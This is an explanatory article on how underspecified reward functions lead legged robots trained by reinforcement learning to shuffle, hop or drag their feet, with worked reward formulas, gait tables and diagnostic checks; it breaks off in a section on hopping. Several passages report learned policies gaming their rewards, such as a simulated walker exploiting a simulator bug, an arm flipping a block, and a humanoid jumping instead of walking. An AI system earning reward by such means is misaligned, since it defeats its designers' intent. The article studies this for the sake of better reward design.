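# Underspecified rewards in robot locomotion: why "walk forward" can produce shuffling, hopping or dragging, and how added constraints narrow the result

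## How a sentence becomes a reward and a reward becomes a gait

Legged robots increasingly learn to walk by trial and error instead of following foot paths programmed by engineers. Engineers write a formula, the reward function, that scores the robot's movement many times a second, and a learning algorithm searches for a controller that earns a high total score. The formula usually starts from a short task description such as "walk forward". That description specifies what the body should do but not how the legs should move, so a robot that shuffles, hops or drags a foot may score as well as one that steps cleanly. A reward is underspecified when unwanted behaviours score as well as the intended one, or better, because the formula omits something the person cares about. A degenerate gait is a way of moving that satisfies the literal objective but not the intent, which is the behaviour the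 person had in mind, including what the description left unsaid.

### One robot in training

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning, and for legged robots most of it takes place in simulation. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) describes a typical set-up. One of its robots is ANYmal D, which has four legs with three motorised joints in each. The robot's learned controller, a neural network called the policy, receives 235 numbers fifty times a second. Forty-eight cover the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity, the position and speed of the twelve joints, and the policy's own previous output. The other 187 are heights of the ground around the robot. The policy outputs a target position for each joint, and a simple motor controller drives the joints towards their targets. The simulator then computes the next 0.02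 seconds of physics, the reward function scores the result, and the cycle repeats.

An untrained policy mostly falls over. An algorithm improves it, in most such projects proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and limits how far the policy can shift in one update. This takes a great deal of practice, so Sabatini and colleagues run 8,192 simulated copies of the robot in parallel. Each copy takes 24 steps before every update, giving a combined total of just over an hour of simulated movement per update and about 36 days over 800 updates. The computer needs far less time. In *Learning to Walk With Less*, Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) trained the Go1, a small quadruped from the Chinese firm Unitree, on flat ground with the same number of copies and completed 500 updates in 9.3 minutes.

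The algorithm maximises the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Affonso and colleagues discount by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward one second (50 steps) ahead counts about 61% as much as an immediate one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the policy optimises the reward "actually implemented, not the intent imagined by the designer," so the person's intent affects this calculation only through the reward.

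### Two translations

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between what a designer wants a system to do, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system does. For a walking robot, the designer translates an instruction such as "walk forward" into a reward, and training turns that reward into a gait.

The first runs from intent to description to reward. A person who asks for walking probably pictures feet that lift, land and alternate, but rarely thinks to mention them. An engineer, or in some recent projects a language model, then has to express the description in quantities the simulator can measure. *ROOT* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, observes that this is fairly straightforward for a target position or a desired speed. Properties of movement that are easier to recognise by eye than to write as formulas are the most likely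 to be left out. Sabatini and colleagues found that in some tasks the G1, a humanoid robot, earned high final rewards without moving naturally, because the reward had not captured what they wanted to see.

In the second translation, from reward to policy, the loss comes from the search. The algorithm improves the policy in small steps and can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained one policy to execute eleven prescribed gaits and another that could coordinate its legs freely, using the same reward and sequence of terrains. The free policy had the lowest joint acceleration in most conditions, but in most comparisons overall some prescribed gait did better. They take this as a sign that unconstrained learning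 can get stuck. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because two of their measures, energy use and body steadiness, are not the reward that the policies trained on.

Affonso and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with their own variant, using the same reward and random seed. After 300 updates, the robot trained with their variant was stepping forward, while the one trained with ordinary PPO was not yet moving forward effectively. Since the reward was the same, the difference must have come from the optimisation.

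A faulty reward and a failure of learning can produce the same behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, demonstrates this in a toy world with pits that the learner ought to avoid, varying only the reward for ending in a pit. Above a threshold of 7.774, heading for the pit becomes the best available policy. At +20 the learner headed there in all ten runs because the reward was faulty. At +5 it also headed for the pit, but a better policy existed and the learner had failed to find it. The paper reports that the +5 case was at first mistaken for a faulty reward. The same caution applies to a shuffling robot, because more training might correct its gait or might only make it better at shuffling.

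### The reward, term by term

Most locomotion rewards have a velocity-tracking term at their centre. In the form that Sabatini and colleagues use, it is

r = exp(−‖c − v‖² / σ²)

The vectors c and v are the body's commanded and actual horizontal velocities, and ‖c − v‖ is the size of the error in metres per second. The constant σ sets the tolerance, and Sabatini and colleagues choose 0.5. The term equals 1 when the body moves exactly as commanded and falls towards 0 as the error grows. If the command is 1 m/s straight ahead, a robot moving at 0.9 m/s has an error of 0.1 and earns exp(−0.01/0.25), or about 0.96. A robot moving at 0.2 m/s has an error of 0.8 and earns exp(−0.64/0.25), or about 0.08. Standing still earns about 0.02.

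A larger tolerance increases the reward for standing still. With σ = 1, a motionless robot would earn 0.37 under the same command. Slow commands have a similar effect, and a motionless robot earns 0.70 at σ = 0.5 and a command of 0.3 m/s. The formula also has no term for the legs, so two robots whose bodies travel at 0.9 m/s both earn 0.96, however their feet move.

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, noted that gaits learned from the task reward alone had not been shown to carry over from simulation to real robots. Engineers therefore add auxiliary reward terms, including penalties, that shape how the robot reaches the goal. The table gives the reward that Affonso and colleagues used for the Go1 and its successor, the Go2. At each step the robot's score is the sum of all the terms, each multiplied by its weight.

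| Group | Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Velocity tracking | Match to commanded horizontal velocity | +1.5 |
| Task | Turning-rate tracking | Match to commanded turning rate | +0.75 |
| Auxiliary | Vertical motion | Squared vertical speed of the body | −2.0 |
| Auxiliary | Rocking | Squared roll and pitch rates | −0.05 |
| Auxiliary | Tilt | Squared departure from level | −2.5 |
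| Auxiliary | Joint torque | Sum of squared torques | −0.0002 |
| Auxiliary | Joint acceleration | Sum of squared accelerations | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Auxiliary | Action rate | Squared change in the policy's output | −0.01 |
| Auxiliary | Feet air time | Time the feet spend off the ground | +0.25 |

Only the last row concerns the feet. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) describes a common version in which each foot earns its reward on landing, according to how long it was in the air relative to a desired duration. The term switches off when the commanded speed is close to zero. It encourages longer swings but doesn't fix the order in which the feet move. Affonso and colleagues deliberately left out any term for a gait pattern or contact sequence so that the gait would emerge from training. On flat ground, the gait that emerges is most commonly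 a trot, according to Bellegarda and Ijspeert. Other teams also reward the robot for having the right feet on the ground at the right moments, as in *SHOES* (2026), which calls its reward the standard quadruped recipe.

The weights determine what happens when terms conflict. In the table, the two task terms can contribute at most 2.25 per step, and velocity tracking is the largest single source of reward. Affonso and colleagues say this imbalance led their ordinary PPO policy to follow the commanded speed at the expense of a level body and proper foot air time. If the penalties for moving are too heavy, however, a robot may earn the most reward by hardly moving. Margolis and Agrawal guard against this by multiplying the task reward by exp(0.02 × auxiliary reward) instead of adding the two. The auxiliary reward is negative, so penalties shrink the total but never push it below zero, and progress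 on the task always earns some reward.

### A vocabulary for gaits

Describing what such a reward leaves out requires a few terms for leg motion. Each leg alternates between stance, with its foot on the ground, and swing, with its foot in the air. One stance and one swing make a stride. Step frequency is the number of strides each leg completes per second. The duty factor is the fraction of the stride that a foot spends in stance. With a stride of 0.5 seconds and a duty factor of 0.6, each foot is down for 0.3 seconds and up for 0.2. The phase offset is how far a leg's cycle is shifted from that of a reference leg, as a fraction of a stride. *Refining Motion for Peak Performance* (2025) describes a general four-legged gait with eight numbers, a duty factor and a phase offset for each leg, in addition to the stride time.

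The familiar gaits differ mainly in their offsets. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the values below for trot and bound, and the rest follow from the gaits' definitions.

| Gait | Feet that move together | Left hind | Left front | Right front | Right hind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | None | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Trot | Diagonal pairs | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
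| Pace | Both feet on one side | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bound | Front pair, hind pair | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pronk | All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming a gait only partly specifies how a robot moves. A trot, for example, can have different duty factors, the fraction of each stride that a foot spends on the ground. Zhu, Ologan and colleagues (2026), in *Duty Factor Predicts Robust Constrained Quadrupedal Locomotion Across Gait Types*, trained a Go2 to trot at duty factors from 0.50 to 0.75 and to walk at 0.75 to 0.90. An average of two feet are on the ground at 0.50, and three at 0.75. Their main finding is that duty factor predicted how quickly the robot recovered from small disturbances better than gait type did.

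The same terms describe the degenerate gaits. In shuffling, the duty factor is close to 1 and the feet barely clear the ground. A robot taking four strides a second at a duty factor of 0.9 lifts each foot for only 0.025 seconds per stride, barely longer than one step of the control loop. In hopping, feet that should alternate leave the ground and land together, usually with a moment when no foot is down. On four legs this is called a pronk, which is a valid gait when intended but degenerate when the goal is a walk. In dragging, a foot slides along the ground during contact instead of staying where it landed. Sabatini and colleagues measure this directly in their humanoid rewards, with a penalty on the summed horizontal speeds of all feet touching the ground. Their quadruped rewards have no such term.

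### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the reward. Underspecification is a property of the reward formula, and one can occur without the other. An underspecified reward may still produce a decent trot. Margolis and Agrawal describe one task with many equally good solutions, of which ordinary training finds only one. Their policy without gait terms could have held its body in any of several postures and, as they put it, "will simply converge to one at random."

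Reward hacking can come from errors in the reward as well as omissions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified if it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the designer would. A reward that omits a criterion scores two gaits equally even though the designer prefers one, and another factor, such as motor effort or ease of learning, decides between them. If a criterion is wrong, the reward ranks the worse gait higher, and better optimisation makes the result worse.

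*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from outside locomotion of a reward that left something out. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. Rewarding height was sensible, but the reward also needed to require that the red block stay upright and sit on top of the blue one. The paper also describes a simulated walker that exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues put cases like the walker's in a separate category because the usual fix is to change the environment rather than the reward, though they acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy.

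*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) gives an example of a reward that misstated the intended behaviour. A legged robot modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*, was meant to roll like a wheel, and it was rewarded both for heading towards a goal and for spinning. When the heading reward dominated, the robot learned a frog-like hop. When the spin reward dominated, it rocked in place. Each term was reasonable by itself, but the balance between them made the wrong behaviour score highest. Adjusting the rewards alone never produced proper rolling. The robot rolled once the researchers also locked its outer joints at 90 degrees, which made the hopping and rocking impossible.

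## Why "walk forward" leaves the legs free

The velocity-tracking term scores only the trunk's motion, so the legs can move in many different ways. In experiments by Margolis and Agrawal, a Go1 receives three numbers as its command: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The policy outputs twelve joint targets fifty times a second, or 600 numbers per second. Most sequences of joint targets would make the robot fall. Those that keep it upright at the right speed still differ in how high the feet lift, how often and in what order they land, and how high the trunk rides.

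Margolis and Agrawal illustrate this with two gaits. A crouching robot keeps its torso close to the ground, while a stomping robot holds its torso high and swings its feet high. Both can walk on flat ground, but only the crouching robot can pass under obstacles and only the stomping robot can climb stairs. Both gaits satisfy "walk forward", and nothing on flat ground favours the one the person had in mind.

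Other gaits also score almost equally. Margolis and Agrawal trained one policy to perform four gaits on command and a second, "gait-free" policy with the same task reward but no terms for gait or posture. The table shows how each performed on the flat ground where it trained and on randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high. Tracking scores are fractions of the maximum reward, and time upright is a fraction of a ten-second trial.

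| Gait | Velocity tracking, flat | Turning-rate tracking, flat | Velocity tracking, platforms | Time upright, platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Pronk | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Pace | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Bound | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gait-free | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

On flat ground, where the robot trained, trotting and pronking differed by only 0.01 in velocity tracking, although pronking is a form of hopping. On the platforms, which were not part of training, the pronk tracked velocity best and the trot stayed upright longest.

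### The near-optimal set

Training rarely finds the exact optimum because it works from noisy samples and stops after a limited number of updates. Any policy that scores almost as well as the best one is therefore a possible result.

A policy's value, V(π), is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, and V* is the highest value that any policy achieves. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, define the near-optimal set as

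R(ε) = {π in F : V* − V(π) ≤ ε}

F is the class of policies being considered, such as all those a particular training set-up could produce. A policy counts as near-optimal if its value is at most ε below the best value.

Let I be the set of policies whose behaviour the person would accept. The reward is adequate at margin ε only if every policy in R(ε) is also in I. If one near-optimal policy is outside I, training can produce a gait the person would not accept, with a near-optimal score.

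As a rough example, the best flat-ground score for velocity tracking is 0.96. A margin of 0.03 includes the trot and the pronk, and a margin of 0.10 includes all four named gaits. Velocity tracking therefore can't rule out hopping at either margin. The scores may be closer than the table suggests, because a policy trained only to bound might do it better than one that also had to learn three other gaits. More thorough training would reduce the margin and exclude gaits that score slightly below the best, but it can't separate gaits that score exactly the same.

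*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for training several near-optimal policies at once, meaning policies whose value is at least α times the best value. The first policy maximises only the task reward and sets the benchmark. Each of the others also earns a reward for differing from the most similar policy in the group, based on their average joint positions and velocities. The method adjusts the balance between the two rewards to keep every policy above the threshold.

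Zahavy and colleagues set α to 0.9 and obtained ten policies for a simulated two-legged body whose only task was to stand. Under some policies the body stood on both legs, and under others it stood on one leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, spread its legs, or stamped. A walking task gave similarly varied results, and lowering α allowed larger differences. Because the method deliberately rewards difference, these experiments show which behaviours a reward permits, not how often ordinary training would produce them.

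Shihab and colleagues point out that near-optimal policies may earn the same reward while differing only in rare situations, so a short video of normal walking can fail to show a difference that matters.

### What breaks the tie

Ordinary training returns one policy from the near-optimal set, and which one it returns often depends on a reward term that engineers added for another reason. Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained a series of higher-level policies to choose among their eleven gaits, each with a different criterion such as low power, little body rotation or low contact force. They ran 100 simulated robots per policy at four speeds on an obstacle course and recorded which gaits each policy chose. The bound kept contact forces low but was not the best gait for following the commanded velocity. When they instead rewarded high values of several of these quantities, the policies often chose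 the pronk.

The velocity-tracking term favours some gaits. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) suggests that most learned quadrupeds trot because trotting keeps the trunk at a nearly constant velocity, which the term rewards. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for reaching a position, it learned an asymmetric gait with three phases. That reward also left the robot's orientation open. Each training run settled on a walking direction at random, so one policy walked towards its front left and another towards its back right.

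Ease of learning also affects which gait emerges. Margolis and Agrawal found that trotting and pronking are easier to learn than pacing and bounding and tend to dominate early in training, although the other two can perform well once found. Chance has a larger effect on humanoids, which have more joints. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports training a simulated humanoid from 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. The reward was the same in every run, but some of the seeds on which training was slow led to hopping on one leg, others to walking backwards, and others to a swirling motion.

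Even after training, the starting state can determine a robot's gait. *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (2024) describes a quadruped whose legs each follow an internal clock, or oscillator. In 500 runs of one trained policy at 1 m/s, the clocks started at random points in their cycles. With the clocks linked as in training, the legs settled into one of a few regular gaits within ten seconds, depending on those starting points. Without the link, the legs kept their initial timing and never converged on a particular gait.

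The simulated environment also affects what a robot learns. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) lists starting states, control frequency, torque limits and the rules for ending a trial among the choices that strongly affect whether training succeeds. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a study of quadrupeds on a vertically moving bridge, reports that the training environment can significantly shape a gait beyond the effect of gait-specific reward terms. A reward for keeping the trunk 0.325 m above the surface also became ambiguous when the bridge moved. The team notes that this reward has only one interpretation on a rigid bridge, and they trained separate policies with two versions of it on the moving one.

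### A joint missing from the reward

When different motions earn the same reward, even a tiny influence can decide between them and push a joint to its limit. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, shows this with a simulated humanoid 1.91 m tall. The policy controls eleven joints, five in each leg and one that twists the waist.

Suppose the reward has no term for the waist angle q, which can range from q_min to q_max. The angle then affects the total reward only through side effects, such as making balance slightly easier. Call their combined effect g(q). If g rises steadily across the range, a larger angle always scores higher, so the best angle is q_max; if g falls steadily, the best angle is q_min. This holds however small g is, because only the joint's mechanical stop opposes it.

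Bora saw this happen on rough terrain after removing a waist penalty, which had come from the configuration of a robot that turns with its hips. The waist moved to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step. This policy had a higher logged reward than the later, corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%). The rewards are not strictly comparable because the corrected policy trained with a different reward formula, but the lower fall rate suggests that the twisted posture helped the robot in some way.

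Penalties on jerky movement would not have prevented this, because a joint resting against its stop has no acceleration and its target does not have to change from one step to the next.

The simplest repair is a penalty on the joint's distance from a preferred angle q₀, which makes the relevant part of the total

g(q) − μ(q − q₀)²

The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. At the upper limit, the slope of this expression is g′(q_max) − 2μ(q_max − q₀). If μ is large enough to make that slope negative, moving away from the limit raises the score, and the best angle lies inside the range.

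A value of μ large enough to move the waist off its limit can still leave it far from the preferred angle. If q₀ = 0, the limit is 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and the side effect is worth 0.1 per radian, any μ above about 0.064 moves the best angle off the limit. Because this side effect is steady, the best angle is then 0.1/(2μ) radians, so μ = 0.1 leaves the waist twisted by about 29 degrees, while μ = 1 reduces the twist to about 3 degrees.

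Bora eventually replaced the penalty with a target waist angle of up to 0.7 radians in either direction, set to zero half the time. The reward for matching it is exp(−(q − target)²/0.2²), where q is the actual waist angle. After the first stage of training with this reward, the robot held its waist between 28 and 36 degrees when commanded to twist 34 degrees. Bora's general rule is that the reward should cover every motorised joint, through either a penalty or a commanded target, and should also discourage the joint from reaching its limits.

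### A tracking term that is flat at its target

Bora's other argument about rewards concerns a quantity that the formula does include. Suppose the command is to stand still, and the robot drifts forward at speed v. Adding the side effects of drifting, g(v), to the usual tracking term gives

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

The slope of the tracking term is −(2v/σ²) exp(−v²/σ²), which is zero at v = 0, so the slope of the total there is g′(0). If drifting has even a small benefit, perhaps because stepping slightly forward is easier to balance than standing, g′(0) is positive and a slow drift scores higher than standing still.

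With σ = 0.5, the tracking term still gives 99% of the full reward at a drift of 0.05 m/s, 96% at 0.1 m/s and 85% at 0.2 m/s. A policy that Bora trained with this term crept forward whenever the command was zero.

The proof guarantees some drift but doesn't determine how much. If the side effects are worth 0.2 for each metre per second, the best speed is only about 0.025 m/s. For the robot to settle at 0.2 m/s, they would have to be worth about 1.4.

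Adding a penalty of λ|v| fixes this because its slope stays the same however small v becomes. Just above zero speed, the slope of the total score is then g′(0) − λ. If λ is greater than g′(0), any slight drift lowers the score. Standing still is then a local maximum, though a much faster speed with large side benefits could still score higher. Bora applied the penalty with a weight of 1.5, only when the command was zero, and measured drift fell to 0.01–0.04 m/s.

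The added penalty also narrows the range of drift that earns nearly full reward. If we ignore side effects, any drift up to 0.05 m/s stays within 1% of full reward under the original term. With the penalty, that limit falls to about 0.007 m/s.

These measurements come from simulation and a single training seed. The proofs don't depend on either, but they assume that side effects push in a consistent direction, which may not be true of every joint on every robot. Bora also extends the argument beyond rewards to the tests that determine when training gets harder and the statistics that measure success.

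### When omitted attributes go to extremes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes. A person wants more of each, but the attributes compete for a limited resource. The machine's objective includes only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

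Suppose the objective includes forward speed but not foot clearance, the height to which the feet lift. If training settled on a gait with clearance above its minimum, lowering the feet slightly would free some of the resource that clearance and speed share. Using it for speed would raise the score, so the gait did not have the best possible score.

Suppose speed x and clearance y are measured on arbitrary scales from 0 to 1, x² + y² cannot exceed 1, and the person values x + y. The best choice is about 0.71 of each, for a total of 1.41. Optimising speed alone gives x = 1 and y = 0, which lowers the total to 1.

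Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that reaching the minimum may still be optimal. Their second theorem proves that any incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off, whichever attributes it includes, if two conditions hold. Any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere. This typically happens when each further improvement in an included attribute is worth less to the person or uses more of the resource.

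A walking robot satisfies only some of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a walking robot? |
|---|---|
| The objective omits something the person values | Yes, for a reward based on "walk forward" alone |
| The person always wants more of each attribute | Not directly: trunk height is best at some middle value, so the attribute has to be closeness to that value |
| Lowering an omitted attribute always allows an included one to rise | Sometimes: lifting the feet takes effort, but a straight waist may cost nothing |
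| The score always rises with each included attribute | Not for velocity tracking, which peaks at the commanded speed; a torque penalty does always favour less torque |
| Every attribute has a minimum | Yes: joints have stops and feet can't go below the floor |
| Optimisation approaches the best possible score | Only roughly, because training can stop at a local optimum |

The most important assumption here is that attributes compete, and the evidence for it is mixed. Margolis and Agrawal found that removing gait terms improved velocity tracking on flat ground, especially when the robot had to run and turn quickly at the same time, so a prescribed gait does compete with the task in those conditions. Power consumption, however, did not go to an extreme. At 1 m/s the gait-free policy used 35 watts, between the trot's 24 and the pronk's 43. But its reward included small penalties on torque and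 joint movement, so it did not omit effort entirely.

The theorem therefore describes a tendency and doesn't predict every gait. It applies best to attributes such as foot clearance that take effort and people want more of. Bora's waist argument needs only a side effect with a consistent direction, which can push a joint to either limit, and doesn't require competition for resources. If an omitted quantity has no effect on the score, neither argument applies and its value depends on chance or the starting state.

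One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. Locking a robot's joint at a fixed angle does this for one attribute, but it is much harder to do for everything a person might care about, because the list is long and partly unknown.

The second remedy is to revise the objective repeatedly. In the model, the person regularly chooses the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Each revision improves the outcome if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly between revisions. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Engineers follow a similar process when they watch a trained gait, add a reward term for whatever went wrong and train again.

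### Telling an underspecified reward from a failed search

When a robot moves badly, the engineer needs to know whether to change the reward or improve the training. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) describes a check called the Optimization Verification test, using the example of a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. If the learned landings are worse than a human pilot's, the engineer scores both trajectories with the same reward. If the human's trajectory scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the training failed to find the better one. If it scores the same or lower, the reward needs to be changed. The human landing doesn't have to be optimal, only better than the learned one.

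For a walking robot, the engineer needs an example of the intended gait on the same body. A hand-designed controller or a policy trained with extra gait terms could provide one. The engineer then scores the example under the original reward, without the extra terms. The engineer should test both gaits with the same commands, starting states and terrain, and without the random variation that training adds to a policy's actions. An animation of the gait isn't enough, because the reward may depend on torques and contact forces that an animation lacks.

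Ng's rule is less reliable when scores are close. Suppose a robot pronks and the person wanted a trot. In Margolis and Agrawal's flat-ground figures, the trot scores 0.95 for velocity tracking and the pronk 0.94, so under a strict reading of the rule the search is at fault. But training can't reliably distinguish gaits that are 0.01 apart, so it makes more sense to use the margin ε again. If the intended gait scores higher by more than ε, the search needs work. If the scores are within ε of each other, the reward is underspecified and needs another criterion. If the intended gait scores lower by more than ε, the reward gives the wrong behaviour a higher score.

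In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, some training runs produced a humanoid that stood still. The standard reward included a bonus of 5 for every step on which the humanoid had not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. The best policies scored about 11,600, so the reward ranked standing still far below the best available behaviour, and the search had stopped too early. To fix this, the researchers removed the bonus during training and restored it to score the finished policies. A poor search can be easier to fix by changing the reward than by changing the algorithm.

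Comparing random seeds is a weaker check, but it doesn't require an example of the intended gait. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained a simulated humanoid mainly to move forward and saw very different gaits from one seed to the next. Some differences came with slower learning or lower final scores, which suggested a local optimum. The rest suggested alternative solutions to the same task. The reward doesn't distinguish between those solutions, so choosing one requires another criterion.

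Neither check can prove that a reward is adequate. Even if the intended gait beats one shuffling policy, other unwanted gaits may score within the margin. A method like Zahavy and colleagues' can search for them by training policies to differ from one another while keeping their scores high. Any unwanted gait it finds proves that the reward is underspecified at that margin, but such gaits may exist even if the search finds none.

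## How shuffling, hopping and dragging each earn the reward

Shuffling, hopping and dragging are common enough that engineers write reward terms against all three. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) uses separate terms for the time each foot spends in the air, for moments when no foot touches the ground, and for feet that slide during contact. A robot can also move its trunk forward for a while without stepping. In a hardware test in *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* (2025), a quadruped's legs pushed its trunk forward for about two seconds while all four feet stayed planted. The researchers intended this to save energy, and their robot steps only when a foot falls outside a set ellipse.

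### Shuffling

According to *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, policies trained on velocity tracking tend to take many small steps because small steps let the robot follow the command with little trunk oscillation.

In a simplified model of walking, the trunk vaults over each planted leg as if over a stiff pole. It slows as it rises over the foot and speeds up as it comes down, so its speed varies within every step even when the average is correct. At a given average speed, this variation grows roughly with the square of the step length, so halving the step length cuts it to about a quarter.

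With σ² = 0.25 in the velocity-tracking term, a trunk velocity error of 0.1 m/s earns 0.96, and an error of 0.02 m/s earns exp(−0.0004/0.25), or 0.998. In the simplified picture, a robot can reduce its error this much by shortening its steps to about 45% of their former length. The reward rises by just under 0.04 if these errors are constant, or by about 0.02 (from an average of 0.98 to 0.999) if they are the peaks of a smooth oscillation. Either gain is small, but the robot receives it fifty times a second, and nothing in the task reward offsets it. Penalties on vertical motion add to the incentive, because the trunk also bobs less when the steps are short.

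Engineers sometimes try to prevent shuffling by tightening the tolerance. *AURA* (2025), which uses AI agents to write rewards, includes the comment in its reward code that a tight tolerance on turning rate "prevents shuffling and enforces turning." This makes sense for a robot that shuffles on the spot when it should turn, because its error stays large. For a robot that already moves at the right speed, however, a tighter tolerance increases the reward advantage of short steps. If σ² falls from 0.25 to 0.09, the rewards for the two errors in the example become 0.89 and 0.996, and the gap between them grows from 0.04 to 0.10.

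The reward is missing a term for lifting the feet. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gives large weights to foot clearance and air time so that its quadruped lifts its feet properly, and *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) includes a "feet in air" reward to stop the feet rubbing on the ground. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) uses a version for the humanoid Digit that penalizes short steps. Each landing subtracts 0.4 points, and each second that the foot was in the air adds one. A swing of 0.4 seconds therefore scores zero, and one of 0.1 seconds scores −0.3. Before weighting, a robot that takes four 0.1-second swings a second with each foot loses 2.4 points a second.

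On a real machine, low feet catch on steps and uneven ground, and quick steps can strain the hardware. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) compared a humanoid's full reward with versions that lacked either the foot-height term or the anti-stumbling term. The full reward produced about 1.9 gait cycles a second with moderate contact forces. Removing either term made the robot move faster and its contact forces spike, which the researchers considered a risk to the hardware. *A Robust Quadruped Robot with Twisting Waist for Flexible Motions* (2024) reports that a policy can also fail on the real robot if its movement frequency is too high or too low.

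### A target position instead of a target velocity

If short steps pay because they keep the trunk's velocity steady, a reward that doesn't require a steady velocity should remove the incentive. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* tested such a reward on the quadruped ANYmal. Each trial lasted six seconds, and the robot received a target between 1 and 5 m away and the time remaining to reach it. The task reward applied only in the last second:

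r = (1/T) × 1/(1 + ‖x − x*‖²)

Here x is the position of the trunk, x* is the target, and T is the length of the rewarded period, one second. A robot at the target earns 1, and a robot one metre away earns 0.5. Throughout the trial, penalties applied to torque, joint acceleration, foot acceleration, collisions and abrupt changes in the policy's output. Under velocity tracking, a robot often has to give up some task reward to reduce such penalties. With the position reward, it could use whichever path and gait kept them low, as long as it arrived in time.

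The robot took larger, smoother steps without any reward for air time. At low speeds, it also needed less effort (the sum of squared torques per metre) than a robot trained on velocity tracking. The difference disappeared at high speeds, and tests on the real robot showed the same trend.

The researchers also trained a third policy that earned the position reward at every step instead of only at the end. The table shows the hardest terrain that each policy crossed in at least 95% of simulated trials.

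| Terrain | Velocity target | Position, rewarded throughout | Position, rewarded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of each step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk around, length | 0.35 m | None | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

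The largest differences are on gaps and pits, where the robot has to speed up, pause or leap. Velocity tracking therefore restricts the trunk too much, in addition to leaving the legs too free. If position is rewarded throughout, the robot earns the most by reaching the target as fast as possible. The researchers did not run that policy on the real robot because its aggressive movements could have damaged the hardware.

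The end-of-trial reward also allowed other unwanted behaviours. When the rewarded period was too short, the policy learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would have made a real robot crash. The policy also learned to wait and then sprint, because walking incurs penalties and delaying them reduces their weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty four seconds away counts only 13% as much as an immediate one. The researchers therefore subtracted 1 from the reward at every step when the robot moved slower than 0.1 m/s and was more than 0.5 m from the target.

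They did not fix the diagonal walking mentioned earlier, in which the leading corner of the body varied from one training run to the next. The researchers suggest that the arrangement of the joints and motors gives the robot its longest reach and greatest power along a diagonal. If so, walking diagonally earns more reward, but which corner leads makes little difference. Diagonal walking becomes a problem when the robot has to go back and forth, because it turns around instead of walking backwards or sideways.

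### Hopping and bounding

Van Marum and colleagues first trained the robot Digit with only three reward terms, which measured how well its velocities and orientation matched the command. Digit learned to jump along with both feet. The researchers note that this behaviour "satisfies the commands" but isn't desirable walking.

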